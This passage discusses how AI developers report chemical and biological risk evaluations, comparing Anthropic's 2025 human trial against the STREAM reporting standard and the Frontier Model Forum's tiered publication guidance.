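STREAM's first version covers question-and-answer tests of models and offers only preliminary guidance on human trials, but its questions fit Anthropic's 2025 trial well. The company reported the group sizes, the time limit, the grader, the absence of safeguards and two thresholds, 2.8 and 5. It didn't report how it had derived the thresholds, whether it had fixed them before seeing the scores, what the margins meant or how far graders agreed. McCaslin and colleagues themselves cite the trial as valuable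 information that outsiders can't fully use unless they can examine the method.

Industry guidance is more reserved about publication. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* puts main findings, study limitations and results on public tests in the tier for publication. Detailed methods, full threat models and detailed interpretation go in a second tier, for trusted networks. Some of that caution is justified, because a precise account of where novices fail could help a novice build a weapon. But explaining what a margin of error means, or saying when a company chose its threshold, would not. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which compares OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's reports with STREAM, argues that fuller publication would let more experts suggest improvements to the tests.

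STREAM grades only the reporting. A developer could earn every point for a trial with eight people in each group and an upper threshold that no result could reach, if it described both clearly.
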